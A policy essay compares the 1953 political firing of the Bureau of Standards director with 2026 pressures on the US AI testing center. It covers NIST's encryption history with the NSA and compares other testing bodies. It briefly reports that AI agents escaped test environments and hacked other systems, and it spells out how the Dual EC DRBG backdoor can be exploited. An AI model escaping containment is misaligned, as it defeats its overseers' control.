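Sinclair Weeks, a businessman, became Secretary of Commerce when the Eisenhower administration took office in January 1953. He had promised a better climate for business, and one of his companies had used AD-X2 to revive an expensive battery. The historian of science Martin (2025) writes that Weeks accused the Bureau of acting prejudicially. Weeks also helped persuade the Postmaster General to suspend a fraud order that had stopped Ritchie's mail for three days.

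On March 4 Craig Sheaffer, an assistant secretary, ordered the Bureau to stop giving the public information about battery additives. The department's publications chief told the Bureau to burn its circular on the subject, but the two settled for locking the copies away. The head of the Bureau's photographic laboratory made a copy of the data behind the circular.

Sheaffer told Astin on March 24 that Weeks wanted his resignation. No previous administration had asked a Bureau director to resign. A week later Weeks told senators that the Bureau's scientists were not objective enough because "they discount entirely the play of the market place."

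Martin writes that censures by dozens of scientific organizations forced Weeks to back down. The American Physical Society declared that scientists must work "without shading" their conclusions under political pressure, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024). As many as 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave, which worried the military because defense research made up 85 percent of the Bureau's program. The head of the Bureau's weapons work warned that his divisions could become useless within a year.

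Weeks also wanted the National Academy of Sciences, a private society of leading scientists that advises the government, to review the battery tests. The Academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused unless Astin stayed on during the review. Weeks agreed on April 17, one day before Astin's resignation was to take effect. He later asked the Bureau's visiting committee to suggest candidates for director. Its members unanimously recommended keeping Astin, and Weeks reinstated him in August.

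The Academy's committee reported on October 30. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) quoted the committee's verdict that the Bureau's tests were "excellent" and the product "without merit." A short account on NIST's website says Astin was reinstated after the Academy's study, but the dates in the longer history show that he got his job back about two months before the committee reported.

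### What the test protected, and what it didn't

Astin's defenders had an advantage because the powder was easy to test. Anyone could buy it and some old batteries, treat half the batteries, and compare them with the rest. The Bureau had published its earlier findings in 1951, so Weeks could not keep them secret. MIT could run its own experiments, the Bureau could check them, and the Academy could judge the work of both.

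The National Bureau of Standards already had sound test results on the battery additive AD-X2 when Commerce Secretary Sinclair Weeks forced out its director, Allen Astin, in 1953. Astin returned because other people had leverage over Weeks. Weeks wanted a verdict that the public would believe, and Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, could withhold it. The military needed the Bureau's engineers, who could leave for better-paid jobs in industry.

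The Bureau also lost more than most accounts suggest. As far as NIST's historian could determine, the Commerce Department never lifted its ban on distributing the battery publications. The Bureau's full test report of April 1953 carried a notice that only the department could release it, and NIST did not clear it for the public until October 2015. The Post Office canceled its fraud order, and the FTC dismissed its first complaint against Ritchie in 1956. A second committee, which reviewed the whole Bureau, recommended that the Secretary and the director divide responsibility for policy on commercial product tests. The Bureau eventually stopped doing such tests.

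The scientists protected the director and the Bureau's reputation, but not the Bureau's freedom to publish this result or keep testing similar products.

### Leaders and reporting lines in 2026

Two heads of the center left within four months. One of them, the AI researcher Collin Burns, held the job for four days in April 2026. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a legal fight with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. If the Post's account is right, Burns lost the job because of his former employer rather than a test result.

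Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced him. The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's resignation on July 20, about three months later. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, noted that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by November 8.

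It is less certain who directs the center's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized an October 12 report by The Information, a news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The account of the plan relies on an unnamed White House official. An unnamed Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, Lutnick gave up some of his control voluntarily.

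The Associated Press (AP) based its November story about informal reporting to a White House office on two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff. The story, carried by ABC News, did not name the office, so the arrangement may or may not be the one The Information described. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the center.

The people at the top of the reported arrangement have also changed. In October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of AI policy (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on November 23 that Clayton would also run the national cyber director's office until the Senate acted on a nominee. If the October plan still stands, some of the center's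 senior officials would report partly to the head of US intelligence.

### What the center stopped publishing

In May, details of the center's testing agreements disappeared from a Commerce Department website, and an order to stop publishing followed in June. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June 9 Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials including Cairncross had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409. The officials worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center could still test models and share results within the government. Asked about the order, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

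After June the center still published assessments of three Chinese models, as well as its incident practices and the draft on uplift, so the AP's statement in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The last assessment before the order and the first one after it were eleven weeks apart, and a gap that long would not by itself suggest that anyone had given an order.

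The missing findings include the results of the center's tests of individual American models. The June order cannot be the only reason, because the center had not published any such results earlier in 2026 either. The order may have prevented reports that the center was planning, but nobody outside the government knows how many.

The AI Action Plan told the center to study whether Chinese models repeat government propaganda or censor their answers, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate," which lets officials decide not to publish. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, cited press reports that the center had left such findings out of its latest assessments.

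No public evidence shows that officials have changed or suppressed a test result because they disliked it. Critics told the AP that this could happen under the new arrangement, but they did not say that it had.

### The objections in Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26, arguing that open findings help other researchers and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role in testing and wanted it to work with the center. But his request, as worded, let the White House withhold whatever it considered dangerous.

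Khanna's August 13 letter to Lutnick, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published, was more pointed. He asked for the specific reasons for both directors' departures, the removal of the agreement documents and the block on reports, and set a deadline of September 1. He wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted Fall as well as Burns, which conflicts with the department's account of a resignation. He also asked how the department would deal with Chinese models while the center had no permanent head.

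Both men based their case largely on competition with China, which may be the argument most likely to persuade this administration. It is a weaker argument for publishing what the center knows about American models, because an unfavorable report could help a Chinese competitor.

In 1953 most of the pressure from Congress was against the testers, with senators writing on behalf of a manufacturer who disliked a result. Budd and Khanna, by contrast, wrote in support of the testers, but a letter from a member of Congress cannot force an administration to publish anything.

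### The case for secrecy and for closeness to the White House

Some secrecy is justified. Attackers can learn what to try from a report that a model can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, and they can use a detailed account of a successful jailbreak as instructions. A finding about biological weapons may be dangerous even after the developer has fixed the model, because the information remains useful.

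These are stronger reasons to withhold details, or to delay publication until the developer has repaired the fault, than to withhold a whole report. The center's assessments of Chinese models gave scores on hacking tests without publishing the attacks, and those models were already available to anyone who wanted to misuse them. An unreleased American model presents less risk of immediate misuse because few people can reach it, though a published score might encourage a foreign government to steal it.

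There is also a good case for bringing the center closer to the White House. The White House official who spoke to The Information blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. The center's tests apparently had little influence when officials shut down Anthropic's Fable model that June, and testers who work near the people making such decisions are more likely to be heard. Supporters of the move also told the AP that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

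But the same officials might then both supervise the testers and decide what to do with a model. Suppose the White House has publicly promised that a new American model is safe, and a test suggests otherwise. A tester whose next job depends on that White House has a reason to play down the result. The center could get most of the benefit by sending its findings to the White House the day it finishes them, while NIST's director keeps control of the center's staff and the wording of its reports.

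### 1953 and 2026, part by part

Weeks removed Astin, a director who had worked at the Bureau for 23 years and whom scientists across the country respected. Burns had been in his post for four days and Fall for about three months, so neither had time to build that kind of support within the center. Both also held a lower position than Astin. The frequent changes themselves weaken the center's leadership, because an acting head who also runs all of NIST has little time to defend the center.

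Research funding from other agencies helped the Bureau in 1953. NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957* describes how these agencies paid the Bureau large sums for research while its basic appropriation was falling. The military depended on that research, which made the staff's threat to resign effective. After the affair, the government transferred 2,000 people who worked on weapons to the armed services, which made the Bureau less dependent on military money but also less necessary to the military. The center has no comparable source of support. There is little sign that the administration has used the center's budget to punish it, since the president asked Congress to raise its funding for 2027.

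Outsiders influenced the choice of what to test in both cases. The FTC and the Post Office asked the Bureau to examine AD-X2, and senators pressed it to do so again. The center takes its subjects from the Secretary's remit and the AI Action Plan. Such influence does no harm as long as the testers choose the method and report whatever they find. The Bureau did both, even when it used a version of Ritchie's procedure.

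The clearest difference is that Weeks tried to withdraw a result many people had already read, whereas the June 2026 order could stop a result before anyone outside the government and the company had seen it. Scientists would then have nothing specific to defend.

### Can outsiders check a secret test?

Outside testing helped protect Astin, and it still protects the center's results on Chinese open-weight models. Other laboratories can download a model such as GLM-5.2 and test it themselves, as UK AISI did. If a Secretary accused the center of getting a result wrong, other testers could report within weeks whether they got the same result.

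They could not do this for an unreleased American model, because few people have access to the version without safeguards and the government's new cyber benchmark is classified. Time is also a problem. The Academy's committee reported more than six months after Weeks agreed to keep Astin on, while Z.ai replaced GLM-5.2 after two months.

UK AISI comes closest to being a second testing laboratory for American models, and its staff do not answer to American officials. But its access depends on the companies, and a White House request interrupted that access in September 2026. A second tester offers little protection against political direction if the officials suspected of it can block the tester's access to the model.

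A panel of scientists with security clearances could do part of what the Academy did. Its members could read the secret questions, examine the records of the model's responses and check the center's scoring. They could then tell the public whether the center's conclusion was sound without revealing the details. The center would have to keep complete records, because the developer might no longer offer the model by the time the panel met. People outside the panel could not repeat the test themselves, as a skeptic with a battery could in 1953, so they would have to trust the panel's judgment.

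Reviewers would also have to know that a finding existed. The center could publish the name of each released model it had tested, the date it finished its report and whether officials had withheld that report. This would let Congress and outside scientists know which reports to request without revealing any weakness that an attacker could use.

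## Independence from intelligence agencies: the encryption record

A testing agency can also lose its independence when its staff accept recommendations from a partner that knows more than they do because they cannot check them. This can happen without anyone firing a director or blocking a report. NIST has had such a partner since the 1970s in the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications and helps protect the US government's own. A hidden flaw in a widely used encryption standard would help the NSA with the first job but make the second harder.

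### DES: better tables and a short key

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wanted one method for encrypting all the government's unclassified data. Few people outside the NSA knew much about cryptography, which the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes as largely the NSA's province until that decade. The Bureau asked the NSA to help judge proposals. The Bureau publicly invited submissions in May 1973, got few replies, and tried again in August 1974. IBM submitted the design that in 1977 became the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

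DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks with a secret key, partly by using eight lookup tables called S-boxes. Critics suspected that the NSA had weakened both the key and the S-boxes. The key had only 56 bits, while Lucifer, the IBM cipher on which DES was based, had used 128. The S-boxes had also changed, and IBM would not fully explain them because the NSA had asked it to keep some of what it had learned private. Branstad, Gait and Katzke (1977) reported on a September 1976 workshop where experts examined the mathematics and judged the algorithm sound, though some objected that they could not assess it completely without IBM's design criteria.

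In late 1977, staff of the Senate intelligence committee investigated the NSA's role in the Data Encryption Standard. They interviewed government and private scientists and wrote a classified study. The committee's published summary, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), reported that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had helped indirectly with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design.

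The committee was right about the S-boxes, but the explanation did not become public until the 1990s. Around 1990 two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a method called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker has the target machine encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way, and tracks how that difference changes inside the cipher. The same key bits mix into both messages, so they cancel out of the difference. If an S-box turns one input difference into a particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can gradually work out the key from that pattern.

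Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and chose the S-boxes to resist it. Under one of the team's rules, no more than eight of the 32 pairs of inputs with a given difference could produce the same output difference. Because of such rules, an attacker would need the target to encrypt about 2<sup>47</sup> (roughly 140 trillion) chosen messages, which is impractical. After talks with the NSA, IBM kept the rules secret because the attack worked on many other ciphers and publishing it would have helped other countries.

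The short key was a real weakness because an attacker can try every key, and 56 bits allow 2<sup>56</sup> of them, or about 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. At a workshop in August 1976, Bureau officials estimated that trying them all would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most participants thought that a purpose-built machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in six months to ten years. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. The machine tried roughly 90 billion keys a second and found the right one after searching about a quarter of the possible keys.

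Each extra bit doubles the work, so with a 64-bit key the same machine would have needed 256 times as long, or about 20 months, to search the same share of the keys. VCAT's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a review by NIST's visiting committee, includes reports by individual outside experts who disagreed somewhat about the key length. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, knew of no technical reason to cut it from the 64 bits first proposed. Steven Lipner of Microsoft pointed out that a shorter key made DES easier to build into the chips of the 1970s.

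Outsiders therefore had two suspicions about DES, one about the length of its key and one about the design of its S-boxes. For 17 years they could confirm only the first, which they could check with arithmetic. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes a former NSA evaluator named George, who said the agency had wanted the algorithm to be as strong as possible and had not expected it to stay in use for so long. His account fits the design of the S-boxes better than the length of the key.

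### The Computer Security Act and the Clipper chip

In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA a larger part in protecting civilian government computers. Congress objected, and in the Computer Security Act of 1987 it made the Bureau, with advice from the NSA, responsible for security standards for federal systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information.

Two years later NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum that gave some of this authority back to the NSA. A working group, half of it chosen by the NSA, had to review NIST's plans for new security techniques before the public saw them. If the agencies still disagreed after 60 days, either could take the matter to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense, and it could go on to the president. NIST could not act on the matter until it was resolved. Felten thought this arrangement was improper, and possibly contrary to the law, if the agencies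 read it as an NSA veto. A new memorandum in 2010 dropped the appeal process and the requirement that NIST wait for a resolution, but kept the review before publication. A 2002 law also directs NIST to consult the NSA, as NIST noted when it announced the 2014 review.

In 1994 NIST issued a standard for the Clipper chip of 1993, using a classified algorithm that outsiders could not examine. The chip encrypted telephone calls, and the government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between NIST and another agency. With a court's approval, the agencies could combine the halves so that police could listen. Companies and some members of Congress strongly opposed the scheme, and few people bought phones with the chip. The MIT cryptographer Ronald Rivest, another of the 2014 reviewers, called the standard a double failure because it had little political support and experts considered it technically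 flawed.

### AES: fifteen designs and one winner

DES needed a successor by the late 1990s, and NIST chose it by a public competition.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 1997 | NIST announces its plan and asks for comments on the requirements |
| September 1997 | NIST invites designs |
| August 1998 | NIST accepts 15 candidates, and their designers present them at a public conference |
| March 1999 | Researchers present attacks and speed tests at a second conference |
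| August 1999 | NIST picks five finalists |
| April 2000 | Researchers compare the finalists at a third conference |
| October 2000 | NIST chooses Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen |
| November 2001 | NIST publishes it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) |

Each team had to publish its complete design and let anyone use it free of charge if it won. Each team also had good reason to look for flaws in the other fourteen designs. Cryptographers in the audience found an attack on Deutsche Telekom's entry, Magenta, before the first conference ended. The NSA advised NIST and measured how fast the finalists ran in hardware, but it did not enter a design.

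NIST could rely on the competition without knowing more than the NSA, because hundreds of specialists who did not work for the NSA would have had years to notice if it had recommended a weak candidate. The winning designers were foreign, which also made it harder to believe that the US government had planted a weakness. Rivest called AES "perhaps the jewel" among NIST's encryption standards. Bart Preneel, a reviewer from the Belgian university where both designers had trained, also admired the competition but warned that such contests are expensive and that NIST could not run one for every standard.

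### Dual EC DRBG and the missing 16 bits

NIST did not hold a competition for random number generators, the programs that produce the stream of unpredictable bits from which a computer makes its encryption keys. A generator starts with a secret number, called its state, and keeps calculating from there. Anyone who learns the state can calculate the rest of the stream and the keys made from it.

In 2006 NIST published a guideline describing four such programs. The NSA had contributed one of them, Dual EC DRBG (Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator). An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. Adding *s* copies of a point P gives *s*P. This is easy to calculate, but nobody had a practical way to work backwards from P and *s*P to *s* for curves of the size NIST used.

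The generator uses two public points, P and Q. With the most common curve, it repeats two steps:

1. It multiplies P by its current state and takes the horizontal coordinate of the result as its new state, *s*.
2. It multiplies Q by *s*, takes the horizontal coordinate of *s*Q, drops the first 16 of its 256 bits, and outputs the other 240.

An eavesdropper who sees an output therefore knows most of *s*Q. The generator's next state comes from *s*P, which looks unrelated. But suppose the eavesdropper knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. Finding *d* from the two points is impractical, but whoever chose the points could have picked *d* first and calculated one point from the other. The attack then works like this:

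1. Take one output and try every possibility for the 16 missing bits. There are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, and about half of them can be ruled out because no point on the curve has that coordinate.
2. Treat each remaining candidate as *s*Q and multiply it by *d*. For the correct one, *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P.
3. Use the horizontal coordinate of that point as the next state, calculate the next output, and compare it with what the generator really produced. Only the correct guess should keep matching.
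4. Calculate every later output.

An ordinary computer can do all this quickly. The points in NIST's guideline came from the NSA.

In 2006 researchers showed that the generator's output was slightly biased. NIST could have fixed this by dropping more bits, which would also have made the attack impractical. If the generator had dropped 128 bits, for example, an eavesdropper would have had to try 2<sup>128</sup> possibilities. The NSA told NIST that the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this.

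### Why NIST kept it

NIST's staff had several warnings before they published. The design had first gone through a financial industry committee in which NIST and the NSA both took part. According to Preneel, when NIST staff asked the company Cygnacom in October 2004 who had generated the points, it replied that the NSA had told it not to discuss that. A patent application filed in January 2005 described how the points could give someone an "escrow key," and how to choose them so that nobody had one.

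NIST kept the generator because the Defense Department was already using it and NIST's staff thought a trapdoor was unlikely. None of the staff specialized in elliptic curves, and they spent most of their time on the other generators. They added a method for choosing new points, but the guideline recommended the NSA's points, and products had to use those to pass FIPS 140 validation. Preneel found the argument about existing users weak. Two computers can communicate with different random number generators, so NIST could have changed the points for new users without disrupting existing ones.

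In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained the possible trapdoor at a cryptography conference. After the security writer Bruce Schneier publicized their work that November, NIST replied that it had "no evidence" that anyone knew the secret number and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. A NIST employee later told the 2014 reviewers that the staff had asked whether they thought there was a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to recommend an algorithm that could have one.

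In September 2013 newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described an NSA program to insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influence standards. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual EC DRBG, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft guidance. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reported that few people had used it, because experts had long suspected it. But according to NIST, more than 50 validated products included it, and some versions of a security toolkit from the company RSA used it by default.

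The NSA has never confirmed that it knew *d*, so the evidence is circumstantial. The agency supplied the points, kept their origin secret, resisted a change that would have closed the trapdoor, and had a program for planting such weaknesses. Felten thought a trapdoor highly likely and Rivest thought it almost certain, but Lipner saw no clear sign that either agency had deliberately undermined the algorithm. Felten believed that NIST had acted in good faith, while Preneel did not think the reviewers had seen enough to rule out complicity by NIST.

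Felten argued that every suspected trapdoor in NIST's standards also made users less safe from parties other than the NSA, in response to the defense that only the NSA could use them. An example came in December 2015, when Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Outside researchers discovered that the firewalls used Dual EC DRBG and that an intruder had replaced the point Q, presumably with one whose secret number the intruder knew.

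### The 2014 review

NIST's director asked the agency's visiting committee to examine what had gone wrong, and the committee recruited outside experts. Its main conclusion was that NIST could ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to judge that advice and reject it. The committee also recommended more cryptographers, more open competitions and better records. Rivest suggested a staff of about 40 cryptographers, when NIST had only a handful.

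The experts had only a few weeks, and NIST could not give them its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had reviewed it. Nobody from the NSA came to their main meeting. They therefore learned most of what they knew about the NSA's influence on NIST from NIST itself. NIST was unusually frank with them, but it had not kept a full account of who had raised which objection and how the staff had dealt with it.

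NIST says it asked for public comments in 2014 and 2015 and finished a new set of procedures in March 2016. It told the reviewers that its standards would now acknowledge everything the NSA had contributed or written. It also lists emails, drafts and meeting notes from the Dual EC work, and its memorandum with the NSA, among the documents it published. The review did not remove NIST's legal duty to consult the NSA.

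### HAWK, withdrawn after eleven weeks

A large quantum computer could break many of the encryption methods that protect the internet. According to *NIST's HQC Announced as a 4th Round Selection*, NIST began an open competition for replacements in 2016. It published the first three standards in 2024. Outsiders eliminated several candidates, including SIKE, which had survived for years before researchers broke it in 2022 with a program that ran for about an hour on a laptop.

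In 2022, NIST started a second contest for more digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. NIST wants people to attack the entries, and *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (Liu, 2025) encouraged members of a public mailing list to do so. *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT* (Le, Bros and colleagues, 2026) estimated that one version of a candidate called SNOVA had about 181 bits of security instead of 310. Four of its seven authors work at NIST. Twenty years earlier, NIST had been unable to examine the NSA's elliptic curve generator properly.

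On May 14, 2026, NIST advanced nine candidates, including HAWK, to the third round (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). HAWK was fast and had short signatures, but its security depended on a fairly new mathematical problem. In explaining NIST's choices, Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) asked for more analysis of that problem.

The problem involves a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025), one of whom had helped design HAWK, had already reported that knowing a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would let an attacker halve HAWK's bits of security, but nobody had shown how to find one.

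Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert on lattices, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions were still impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as large to regain its intended security, which would have removed much of its appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June, and Straznickas and Weis (2026) published the attack on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day (NIST, *Round 3 Additional Signatures*).

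Outsiders also exposed a false alarm that summer. In June four cryptographers proposed a much more damaging attack, which relied on assumptions they had not tested. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, describes using AI models to implement the attack over about two days. Its key step succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a toy version of HAWK, and in none of 51 attempts on a version twice the size. Saarinen traced the failure to one of the assumptions and published the finding on July 5.

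NIST's process worked in the case of HAWK because the flaw was found before anyone relied on the design. The attackers gave the designers time to check their work and published code that others could run. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) publicized the flaw, although the university's own researchers had helped design HAWK. By contrast, NIST knew of the possible trapdoor in Dual EC DRBG before publishing the generator and left it in place for seven years.

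The episode also exposed a weakness in the process, because two years of expert review had missed a flaw that a model found in 60 hours. Someone else with such a model could have found the flaw, kept quiet, and waited for the government to adopt HAWK. NIST therefore has good reason to run the best available models on every candidate before it chooses. A closed review would not have solved this problem, because fewer people would have been looking for flaws and NIST might never have heard from Anthropic.

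### The NSA as author and judge

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps to set the threshold for the classified cyber test, and its director decides which models have crossed it. This roughly reverses the roles in encryption, where NIST makes the decision and must consult the NSA. The 2014 reviewers wanted NIST to be able to reject the NSA's advice, which it can't do here because the decision belongs to the NSA's director.

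The Federation of American Scientists criticized this arrangement in October 2026, arguing that no outside expert can catch mistakes when the same official sets a standard and applies it. It proposed that research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which work mainly for the government, assess the evaluations. These centers have secure buildings and do not depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. The centers' review would add time, and it would provide more independence from the developers than from the NSA, because the centers already work with the agencies they would be checking.

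One objection is that a test of hacking ability must stay secret to remain useful. A good encryption algorithm can be published safely because it is secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. But publishing a test can ruin it, because the tasks may end up in models' training data. Some tasks may also reveal software flaws that nobody has repaired yet.

That is a convincing reason to keep the tasks secret, but a much weaker reason to hide who proposed the threshold, how uncertain the scores are, or whether other agencies objected. It is no reason to exclude reviewers with security clearances.

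The NSA's incentives are harder to infer than they were with encryption. It might want a low threshold so that developers offer it more models to examine early. It might want the software flaws that a model finds to stay unrepaired so that it can use them against foreign targets. But it also has to defend American networks, which gives it reason to measure the danger accurately. There is no public evidence that it has misused its role, and a badly chosen threshold would be easier to correct than a trapdoor, which can remain in products for years. The greater concern is that outsiders would not notice a bad threshold. Shumow and Ferguson needed only NIST's published text to find the problem with Dual EC DRBG, but outside researchers cannot examine a classified test in the same way.

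### Safeguards for a classified test

Outside review can work even when the material is secret. Senate staff reviewed DES in 1977, and their public summary was right about the S-boxes when independent scientists could not tell whether it was. The order could provide for a similar review every year by people who have clearances but do not depend on the NSA for their jobs or contracts.

It would take little work to keep a written record of who proposed each task, who chose the threshold, what NIST advised, and why the other agencies accepted or rejected that advice. An office outside the NSA should keep this record, because the 2014 reviewers had to wait for the NSA to clear NIST's own correspondence.

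Felten suggested that NIST could have removed all doubt about Dual EC DRBG by choosing its points at random in public. The NSA could do something comparable by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the test and its threshold before it examines a model. This short string of characters would reveal nothing about the tasks, but a reviewer could later use it to confirm that nobody changed the test or the threshold after seeing a result.

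NIST also needs people who can disagree with the NSA on technical grounds, as it now has in encryption. The center's staff already run their own unclassified hacking tests. If those tests ranked models very differently from the classified test, reviewers could start by investigating the discrepancy.

The most effective safeguards in encryption are not available for classified tests of AI models. NIST cannot invite the public to attack a secret test for two years, as it did with the AES candidates. People who distrusted Dual EC DRBG could use one of the three other generators in the same guideline, but a developer that distrusts the classified test has no approved alternative and can only decline to take part.

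## Other kinds of agency that could do the testing

Congress could move frontier testing from NIST to a research institute, a regulator, a security agency, private auditors or a government-funded laboratory. Britain has a research institute for this, and the European Union has a regulator. Members of Congress have proposed several of the others.

| Tester | Measurement | Cooperation | Depth | Leverage | Independence |
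|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agency (the center) | Careful methods, small staff | Voluntary | What developers agree to | None of its own | Weak; the Secretary of Commerce sets its tasks |
| Research institute (UK AISI) | Strong, but its methods have no official standing | Voluntary | What developers agree to, with more staff to use it | Advice to ministers and other agencies | Weak in law; ministers control it |
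| Regulator (EU AI Office) | Has to build expertise | Compulsory, so companies may share the minimum | Can demand access | Fines and sales restrictions | Courts can review its decisions |
| Security or weapons agency (NSA, Energy Department) | Best on secret subjects | Companies may fear other uses of what they share | Secure buildings and computers | Whatever a law or order grants | Has missions of its own, and publishes little |
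| Licensed private auditors | Varies by firm | The developer is the client | Set by contract and license | Through the agency that licenses them | The developer pays them |
| Federally funded research center | Can pay for scarce experts | Voluntary, unless a law says otherwise | What developers agree to | None of its own | Long contract, but a single sponsor |

### Britain's research institute

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of a 2023 government taskforce and was not created by an act of Parliament. Developers can refuse to work with it, and ministers can change its tasks. In February 2025 ministers replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security," which Brookings interpreted as a shift toward national security and crime. The American center went through a similar change four months later.

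The institute gets its influence through other parts of government. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the institute's work feeds into regulatory regimes and that it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Staff who find something alarming therefore have colleagues who can explain it to the people in charge.

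These connections are personal, so they could disappear when someone changes jobs. The institute is also in an easier political position than the center, because most of the developers it tests are American and an unfavorable result causes fewer political problems for the British government than it would for the US Commerce Department.

UK AISI is good evidence that a tester can matter without legal powers. It is weaker evidence against putting the tester in a standards agency, because UK AISI's advantages are money, staff and access to senior officials, and an American administration could give all of these to a center inside NIST.

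### Europe's regulator

The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. The Act's rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If these don't answer its questions, it can evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's sale or recall it.

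The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, and one with a turnover of €100 million could owe up to €15 million.

By December 2026 the Commission had used these powers mainly to ask questions, and had not announced a fine or taken a model off the market. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

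Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts such internal testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the regulator's power to compel has much the same gap as the center's remit, which covers "commercial" systems.

A regulator may keep the companies' cooperation. In its June plan, OpenAI pointed out that American companies had signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document that helps developers show they comply with the Act. But signing a code requires much less trust than showing inspectors an unreleased model, and four months is too short a period of enforcement to tell whether developers are withholding anything. A developer that dislikes the rules can also release its models later in Europe, or not at all.

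### Agencies that know the secrets

Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories know how nuclear weapons work, and NSA staff know how real attackers break into networks. Either group could judge some dangerous model answers that the center's staff could not.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would set up a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers whose systems exceed a set amount of computing power would have to submit them for testing before selling them. According to the text on congress.wiki, the program would test for abilities such as self-replication, scheming and automated AI development. The results would inform a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licenses and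 continuous monitoring of AI hardware.

A computing threshold is easy to apply because a developer can calculate the figure before anyone tests the model. But a developer that trains more efficiently could build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold.

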